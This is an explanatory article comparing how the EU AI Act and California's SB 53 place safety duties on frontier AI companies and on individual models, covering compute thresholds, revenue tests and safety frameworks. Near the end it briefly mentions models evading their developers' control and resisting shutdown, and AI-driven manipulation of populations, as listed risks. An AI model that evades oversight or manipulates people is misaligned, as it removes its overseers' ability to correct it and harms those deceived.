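# How the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 combine duties on AI companies with duties on each model

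## Duties on the company and duties on each model: how the two laws combine them

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a general law on artificial intelligence, with one chapter on the makers of large, general-purpose models. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is far shorter and deals mainly with the most severe risks from such models. A Californian company that sells its models in the EU has to obey both laws, because Article 2 of the AI Act covers anyone, wherever they are based, who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, meaning that they make it available there for the first time. This description of Article 2 follows the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

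Each law contains two kinds of duty, both of which bind companies. Company-level duties cover how a company manages risk across all its models, through measures it has to set up once and maintain. Model-level duties arise from a particular model, and the company has to carry them out again for each model.

### The basic terms

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by running the model on data. This process is called training, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Both laws use training compute to pick out models. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, and California's is 10^26, ten times as many.

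SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the AI Act's term for roughly the same thing is "general-purpose AI model". Within that group, each law singles out a top class, which SB 53 calls "frontier models" and the AI Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The two terms have different meanings, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also cautions. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally belong to the European class but not the Californian one.

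The two laws also use different terms for the companies they regulate. The EU regulates the "provider", which develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. California regulates the "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. It puts heavier duties on the "large frontier developer", a frontier developer that together with its affiliates has more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and frontier developers report to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

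### One company, one model

Tamarack is an invented company based in San Francisco, with revenue of $2 billion last year and customers in the United States and Europe. It has trained a model, T-4, with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its engineers use T-4 internally for four months to write code and run experiments before the company releases it.

SB 53 requires Tamarack to write, publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind. This is a company-level duty, which Tamarack would owe even in a year when it released nothing. When Tamarack releases T-4, it must also publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and a summary of the risk assessments.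 This duty applies to each model, so T-5 will need its own report.

Suppose that in the second month of internal use Tamarack stops vetting new engineers, and one of them copies T-4's weights. Only a company-level duty covers this failure, because it lies in how Tamarack runs its business. No transparency report is due yet, and even a careful one would describe the model. Suppose instead that Tamarack's framework is excellent, but T-4, unlike its predecessors, can give expert help with making a pathogen. Outsiders would not learn this from a general account of Tamarack's methods. They would learn it, if at all, from a document in which Tamarack has to report what it found in T-4.

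### Where each law puts its duties

The two laws put the company-wide layer in different places, which has many practical consequences. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a particular class of model to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission that such a model exists. Article 55 does not require a framework for the whole company. The Act does contain one plainly company-wide duty, the copyright policy that Article 53 requires of every provider of a general-purpose model. The rest of the company-wide layer comes mostly from the Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Providers that follow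 its Safety and Security chapter write a company-wide "Safety and Security Framework" and a confidential Model Report for each model.

California's statute itself requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it (section 22757.12(a)). A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty.

California's company-level layer is stronger in one respect, because a large frontier developer cannot opt out. But the statute sets no standard for how good the developer's framework has to be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative staff analysis, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards and has developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The binding text of the EU AI Act, by contrast, imposes a substantive duty on providers to mitigate systemic risks, but leaves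 the company-wide document to a code that they may decline to sign. A provider that declines must still satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means, so it will need a method of some kind, though not necessarily in the form the Code lays down.

### The case for regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for company-level regulation. The Carnegie Endowment published the essay in July 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature. Dean Ball is a policy researcher, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They call their approach entity-based regulation, where the entity is the business that develops the models.

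Ball and Ramakrishnan first criticize using the model as the unit of regulation. Lawmakers had used training compute to estimate danger, assuming that larger training runs produce more dangerous models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before answering. Its results improved with the computing power it used while answering, which a count of training compute leaves out. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below a 10^26 threshold. Developers can also run hundreds of such small models in parallel as a single system. They see no reason to assume that this system is safer than one big model merely because each part took less training.

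Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would be worse, for now, to drop the proxy and attach duties directly to dangerous capabilities. Researchers still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and a company that owed duties only after finding such a capability would have a reason not to look for one.

The stronger half of the essay concerns risks that no rule about individual models can address, however well it defines which models it covers. A rival state could steal a valuable algorithm from a poorly secured laboratory. A company could quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to catch such failures. A developer could own both a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. An assessor who examined each model alone might pass both, although they are dangerous when used together.

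They compare AI with banking and medicine. American law regulates many financial firms at the company level because their products change quickly and a failure of process can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates drugs one at a time because development is slow and a pill already shipped does not usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, since attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards and the developer has to keep watching for them. This fits a model that customers use through the developer's own servers, but it fits less well when the developer has published the weights, because downloaded copies, like pills already shipped, are beyond its control.

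For example, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general AI research and development. Such a company would report regularly on new capabilities and the precautions it had taken, and again whenever it made a major risky decision, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a "new model".

They also separate what brings a company under a law from what the law then requires of it. A statute could apply to any developer that has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, perhaps with a spending test as well, and then regulate the developer's conduct as a whole. They call this a sensible intermediate step. California enacted something close to it weeks later, with a revenue test instead of a spending test. SB 53 does not go as far as their argument, though. For instance, the framework it requires must cover the security of unreleased weights,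 but the statute's list of required contents does not include the theft of algorithms.

The main objection is that a law aimed at big companies misses dangerous models from small ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly concede this, writing that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, entity-based rules would still be necessary at the frontier but might no longer be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for AI development behind the frontier. They are less worried about companies splitting up to stay under a threshold, because courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and there are few firms to watch. SB 53 addresses such splitting by counting affiliates' revenue.

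Another criticism concerns the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The claim about the law is fair for SB 53 but too broad for the EU AI Act, because Article 55 requires mitigation, although it remains to be seen what the Commission will accept as enough.

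### The case for regulating the model

Rules about models have an advantage in timing. For years developers improved their models mainly through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Caputo (2025) explains that this suited regulators because they could track which companies were gathering the resources for a large run. They could also roughly forecast what the model would be able to do from "scaling laws", the observed regularities linking those resources to performance. Governments could therefore prepare and leave all but a few large companies alone. Bommasani and colleagues similarly note that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, if only for its own budget, so it can know early whether a law with a compute threshold covers it. Test results are available later, and the number of users later still.

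A document about a single model also gives outsiders something definite to check. If Tamarack publishes a report on T-4, a researcher with access to T-4 can run tests and compare the results with the report. A statement that the company takes a layered approach to risk is much harder to test. A model-level duty can also apply to a company of any size. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups stressed this last point in opposing SB 53, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. They wanted the bill to "focus on model risk, not developer size", and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build an influential and potentially risky model. They overstated how much the bill left out, because a frontier developer below the revenue line still has to publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents. But it is exempt from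 the framework requirement, and the civil penalty clause names only large frontier developers.

One problem with the model-level approach is that it is hard to say what a model is. Caputo sees growing evidence that the era of pretraining is ending, which would weaken the forecasts that made compute useful. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers now make products by adjusting and combining models they already have and wrapping software around them. Requiring a new report after every small change would be unworkable, but a looser rule might miss an important change.

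SB 53 leaves this problem to the company. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" frontier model, and a large developer's framework must describe how the company decides that a modification is substantial. The report must also summarise the assessments the company made under that framework. So Tamarack's company-level framework governs when it reports on a model and much of what the report contains. A vague framework will probably lead to vague reports.

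### How California arrived at its mixture

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. SB 1047 proposed strict duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down completely. They would also have needed an outside auditor to check their compliance, and the bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

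Newsom then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group. Its final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, appeared on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, under which companies disclose what they know about risk and others gain the means to check it. To decide whom to regulate, the group preferred thresholds that match the rule's purpose and cautioned against generic tests of company size. Such tests could miss a small developer like DeepSeek, and could also cover a huge firm from another industry that was only trying out AI.

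Wiener's new bill used a size test anyway, but combined it with the compute test. This avoids covering huge firms from other industries, which will not have trained a frontier model, but it does not address small developers with dangerous models. In the statute's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed.

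SB 53's final balance between duties on the company and duties on each model was set late. Amendments of 5 September 2025 created two tiers of developer and required a framework only from the upper tier. By the Assembly committee's hearing six days later, the bill had also lost its requirement for independent audits from 2030, and its maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier version would have made assessments of models in internal use public, but the bill now required developers to send confidential summaries to Cal OES instead. These cuts weakened the company-level duties most. Outsiders can examine a released model, but without audits they have few ways to find out whether a company follows its own framework, other than through employees who speak up or a lawsuit by the Attorney General.

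Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The text sets no starting date for these duties, so they took effect on 1 January 2026 under the usual Californian rule. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. From that date, Cal OES and the Attorney General must send the legislature yearly, anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Ball, one of the report's advisers, has since joined OpenAI.

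### How the European Union arrived at its mixture

The first draft of the AI Act did not include general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them as generative AI spread rapidly, according to a legal commentary titled *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. The Act follows the pattern of European product-safety law, with its concepts of providers, conformity assessments and placing on the market, which probably explains why Article 55 starts from the model. The company-wide framework came later, in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

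The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties on providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until 2 August 2026, when Article 101, on fines, began to apply, along with the Commission's powers to demand documents and evaluate models. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

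The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The amended articles in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* still give August 2025 for the duties, August 2026 for fines and August 2027 for older models.

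The Omnibus changed how the Commission can endorse a code of practice. Until then the Commission could have approved a code through a formal implementing act. The new Article 56(6) removes that power and has the Commission publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate. The accompanying recital describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and states that they give no presumption of conformity. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, as it has found this one. But a company that follows the Code, which is the basis for the EU's company-wide duties, cannot treat its signature as proof that it has met Article 55.

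The table shows the four layers as of December 2026. It leaves out incident reports, which are due when something goes wrong.

| Layer | Document | Recipient | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, company | Safety and Security Framework (Code of Practice, voluntary) | AI Office | The provider follows the Code's Safety and Security chapter and has, or will have, a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk |
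| EU, model | Notification (AI Act, binding) | European Commission | A model meets, or will meet, the systemic-risk threshold |
| EU, model | Model Report (Code of Practice, voluntary) | AI Office | The provider places the model on the market |
| California, company | Frontier AI framework (SB 53, binding) | The public, on the company's website | The company is a large frontier developer |
| California, company | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use (SB 53, binding) | Cal OES, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the large frontier developer sets and gives to Cal OES |
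| California, model | Transparency report (SB 53, binding; large frontier developers add risk-assessment summaries) | The public, on the company's website | A frontier developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model |

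## Deciding which companies and models are covered

Under either law, a company must first work out how many operations it has used, or will use, to train its model. In the EU, that number usually determines whether the heavier duties apply. California adds a test of the company's revenue.

### Calculating training compute

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes how developers can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware used to train it. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

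The design-based method uses an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (essentially the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

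Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but below California's. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both.

The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the number of seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieve. The guidelines put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second. If 100,000 of these chips run for 88 days at 40 per cent of that speed, they perform about 3 × 10^26 operations.

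Counting only pretraining underestimates the computation used to train most current models, because developers continue training them afterwards. Both laws count this later training. SB 53 names fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The model passes the EU threshold an eighth of the way through pretraining and California's threshold two-thirds of the way through reinforcement learning.

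The Commission gives more detail than California about which compute to count. Its general rule is that providers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute used to produce all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. It can leave out safety testing and failed experiments that informed its researchers but did not contribute to the model's capabilities. SB 53 mentions the original training run and later modifications but not synthetic data, so a developer could reasonably arrive at different totals for the same model under the two laws.

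The Commission also accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, while SB 53 specifies no margin of error. If a model's estimate is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, an error of that size could put the true figure at 8.4 × 10^25, below California's threshold.

### The European test

Whether a model is general-purpose under the Act depends on how many different tasks it can perform competently. The Act sets no numerical threshold, but the Commission's guidelines offer an indicative test, which a model meets if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 operations purely to transcribe speech meets this test but is not general-purpose, because it does only one job. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is still general-purpose if it proves to be broadly capable.

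Under the EU AI Act, a company places a model on the EU market if it offers access there through a website, a download or an app. A developer outside the EU can also become a provider if it supplies a model to a foreign app maker that then sells the app in the EU. The developer avoids this only by clearly excluding the EU market, in which case the app maker becomes the provider.

A company that answers yes to both questions must meet the basic duties of Article 53. It must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties do not apply to providers that release a model free of charge under an open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information.

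The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model then counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and the open-source exemption no longer applies. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its compute use while it develops the model.

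Article 52(2), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, allows the provider to contest the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as test results showing that the model falls well short of the most advanced ones. It cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of what Article 55 already requires. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

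Providers can rebut the classification of their models, which makes the European test less rigid than a fixed threshold. In assessing a rebuttal, the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, and it expects the level of the "most advanced models" to rise over time. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations may have been close to the frontier in 2024 and well behind it in 2026. Its provider still has to notify the Commission, but has a much better case for rebuttal than the provider of a model trained with 30 times the threshold.

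The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if it judges that the model matches the most advanced ones in capability or impact. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The extra duties start when the Commission informs the provider, which can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it and did not. The duties then run from the moment the model met the condition that required notification, and the provider may face a fine.

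The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. Its indicative threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, this means more than 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are likely to be this large at present. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too.

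The European Commission still listed 10^25 as the systemic-risk threshold on its explanatory page in April 2026, and there is no known later change. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. It would do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so the threshold could change without another amendment to the AI Act.

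### The Californian test

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later training that the developer applies. A start-up that downloads such a model and fine-tunes it with little compute seems to fall outside the law, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use".

A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it starts to train a frontier model, even if it never finishes or releases it. In the earlier example of a model that crosses the compute threshold during reinforcement learning, the date depends on the developer's plans. If the developer intended from the outset to do both pretraining and reinforcement learning, it was a frontier developer from the first day of pretraining. If it decided on reinforcement learning only later, it probably became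 one when that stage began. Outsiders would struggle to tell which, because SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU notification, which puts a company's plans on record. A company below the revenue threshold may not have to publish anything until it deploys the model.

Frontier developer status also appears to be permanent. The definition in AGORA's copy of the statute covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that goes back to building smaller models keeps the status.

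Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the last calendar year. All revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI. An affiliate is anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory that belongs to a large technology group is therefore a large frontier developer from the start. If the group holds a minority stake instead, its revenue counts only if the stake gives it control.

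Most of SB 53's requirements apply only when a company meets both the compute and the revenue tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California has no counterpart to the EU's rebuttal or designation, so it cannot exempt a harmless model above the compute threshold or, without new legislation, cover a dangerous one below it.

### Three companies compared

The combinations are easier to follow with three invented companies. All are based in California and sell their models in the EU.

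- Company A had $4 billion in revenue last year and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.
- Company B had $300 million in revenue and has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations.
- Company C had $4 billion in revenue, like A, but its largest model took only 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Tamarack, from the earlier example, is in the same position as A. The table applies if none of the three has persuaded the Commission to reclassify its model.

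| Duty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU: authorised representative in the Union | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU: notification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU: model evaluation, risk mitigation, serious-incident reports and cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California: frontier AI framework | Yes | No | No |
| California: summaries of internal-use assessments for Cal OES | Yes | No | No |
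| California: transparency report | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments | Short version | No |
| California: critical safety incident reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| California: ban on materially false statements | About catastrophic risk and its own framework | About catastrophic risk | No |
| California: whistleblower rules | Protection and an anonymous internal channel | Protection | No |

The three companies have the same duties in the EU because the European test does not depend on revenue. If they follow the Code of Practice, each will also write a Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report. Company C has the best chance of rebutting the presumption, since its model is closest to the threshold.

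Each company has different duties under California's SB 53. C has none because it has never trained a frontier model, even though its revenue is more than 13 times B's. B has to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but it doesn't have to explain how it manages catastrophic risk.

### Why the laws use these tests

California added the revenue test to protect small companies. In July 2025 the bill covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month, proposed adding a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September the threshold had risen to $500 million, one of several changes that the committee attributed to opponents' concerns. The statute's findings also refer to sparing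 smaller companies "behind the frontier".

The other main reason is that companies can tell early whether they are covered. A company can estimate its compute before training, and on 1 January it knows the previous year's revenue at least roughly. The Commission favors training compute because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily, though it concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

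When the Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions for possible changes, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The current tests do well on the first two criteria but less well on verification, because developers often keep their training compute secret and private companies need not publish their revenue.

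### What the thresholds miss

The most serious gap is for capable models that take relatively little compute to train. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can produce such models. Suppose Company A uses its 3 × 10^26 model to train a small one with 8 × 10^24 operations. The small model may have much of the large one's ability, but it falls below both thresholds. The Commission's guidelines expressly allow A to leave out the large model's training compute when counting the small model's.

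The Commission could designate the small model, if it learns enough about it, or treat it as a continuation of the large one. The guidelines count a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's life, and they list distillation among the techniques that make the boundary hard to draw. They do not explain how this fits with leaving out the parent's compute, so A would be wise to ask the AI Office before assuming that its small model is exempt.

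California's SB 53 clearly leaves out the small model. A is a large frontier developer, but its framework has to cover only its frontier models, and it doesn't have to produce transparency reports for the others. SB 53 encourages A to report critical safety incidents involving those other models but doesn't require it. Under the July 2025 version, once a developer had trained one model above 10^26 operations, its duties extended to its foundation models in general, and it had to explain how it excluded any that posed no material catastrophic risk. This was close to the intermediate step that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended. The September amendments removed the best protection against this gap by excluding models below the compute threshold.

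The revenue test misses companies that have plenty of money but few sales. Investment does not count as revenue, so Company B could raise $10 billion, spend most of it on training and still have only the lighter duties. This could realistically happen, because an AI laboratory can spend years on research before it sells much. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would use a broader test. Its criteria for size include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development. Such criteria would cover a rich laboratory with no product, but valuations can change sharply and are hard to establish for a company whose shares do not trade.

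The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue. If B's revenue rises from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027, SB 53 will treat it as a smaller developer throughout 2027. It will become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, with no grace period for writing its framework. Until then, it could release a widely used model without publishing any account of the catastrophic risks. Similarly, a company whose sales collapse keeps the heavier duties until the end of that year.

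Fixed thresholds may also influence what companies do. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers fear a "regulatory cliff" at these thresholds. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could trim it slightly and avoid SB 53 altogether. This is unlikely to matter for the leading companies, because their models are far above the threshold and competition pushes them to use more compute. A company like B has more reason to do this, although trimming its model would not reduce its European duties.

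### How many companies are covered, and what may change

Estimates of how many companies and models are covered are rough. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported outside analysts' estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, and Brookings describes SB 53 as applying to a handful of actors. That model count is now more than a year old and has probably risen. The EU's systemic-risk class should be much larger because its threshold is ten times lower. A firmer European count should come from the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date.

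Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicts that cheaper computing and continued investment will bring more developers above California's compute threshold, and describes the Department of Technology's yearly review as the law's way of responding. The threshold could also become too high. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, so some dangerous models may be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

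The California Department of Technology must review both the revenue threshold and the compute threshold in its first report, due by 1 January 2027. It must follow any federal definition that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited public comments until 1 June 2026. As of August, the state's register of agency reports showed no filing under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

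The department can only recommend changes. The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the Attorney General redefine the covered developers by regulation from 2027, but the September amendments removed that power, so any change now needs a new statute.

The Government Operations Agency, with outside experts, prepared a separate state report that could lead to wider changes. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announced it on 18 November, the report's recommendations include state-set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. If the legislature adopted that proposal, companies B and C would both have to meet state safety standards that SB 53 does not impose on anyone.

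## Writing the company-wide safety framework

California requires every large frontier developer to have a written safety framework, and providers that follow the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice need one too. Companies were writing such documents before either law applied to them. By November 2025, at least 12 AI companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most covered cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirror what the industry already does, while stricter bills failed.

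Frameworks usually follow an if-then pattern. The company names a dangerous capability, decides how to test for it, and sets out the safeguards it will add if a model has it. The two regimes differ in how much of this they leave to the company.

### The ten subjects California requires

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" each of ten subjects for its frontier models. Section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code lists the subjects.

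Capability thresholds are the most important subject, because much of the framework depends on them. The company must explain how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute's definition of that risk covers models that give expert-level help with CBRN weapons, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of their developer or user. Tamarack, the invented company from the earlier sections, might set its biology threshold at the point where T-4 enables people with an undergraduate degree to complete the hardest steps in making a pathogen. It could test this by giving one group of volunteers access to T-4 and another group only the internet. The statute allows several tiers of threshold, but it doesn't fix where any tier begins or require thresholds to be numerical.

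The company must then describe the mitigations it applies in response to its assessments. If T-4 crosses the biology threshold, Tamarack might add a filter that blocks dangerous questions or offer the full model only to laboratories it has checked.

The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. This description would be the natural place to say who can stop a release, although the statute does not require a name or job title.

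The company must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its mitigations work. A framework stating that Tamarack hires outside testers when it thinks they would be useful would probably satisfy this wording. The statute does not require particular tests or a particular level of independence for testers.

The company must explain how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". Tamarack's framework therefore has to cover theft by its own staff as well as by hackers. In the earlier example, one of its engineers copied T-4's weights after the company stopped vetting new staff.

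Four of the remaining subjects concern governance. The company must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and what internal practices ensure that staff carry all this out. It must also describe how it updates the framework, including how it decides when it has modified a model enough to need a new transparency report. A later section covers the tenth subject, catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models.

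### "Write, implement, comply with"

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer has to "write, implement, comply with" its framework and post it prominently on its website. Because the developer must comply with the framework, it violates the law if it breaks a commitment it published there. A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of doing this when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

As a result, companies partly write their own legal obligations. Suppose Tamarack promises that an outside laboratory will test every frontier model for four weeks before release, while a competitor promises to consult experts "where appropriate". If both release a model after one week of outside testing, only Tamarack has clearly broken the law. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, and a careful lawyer would probably advise Tamarack to loosen its wording.

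Companies also have some reasons to make their frameworks specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A detailed framework may also reassure business customers. But a company can disregard these reasons if a specific promise becomes expensive.

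A company may redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review that ends with no changes is lawful. If the company makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification. The section does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification, and no official has to approve it.

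The 30 days seem to run from the change itself. If Tamarack raised its biology threshold on 1 March and released T-5 under the new threshold on 10 March, it could apparently wait until 31 March to publish the new framework, three weeks after customers started using T-5. T-5's transparency report, due on release day, would have to summarise the risk assessments, so an attentive reader might notice the change earlier. But the 30-day rule doesn't entitle the public to see a change before the company acts on it.

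### What the Code of Practice asks for

Signatories to the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commit to a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework. The glossary defines state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. California's SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it incorporates best practices.

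Four risks are on every signatory's list:

- help with CBRN attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, so the European list is broader than California's. For example, a manipulation campaign that altered an election without killing anyone or damaging property would not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

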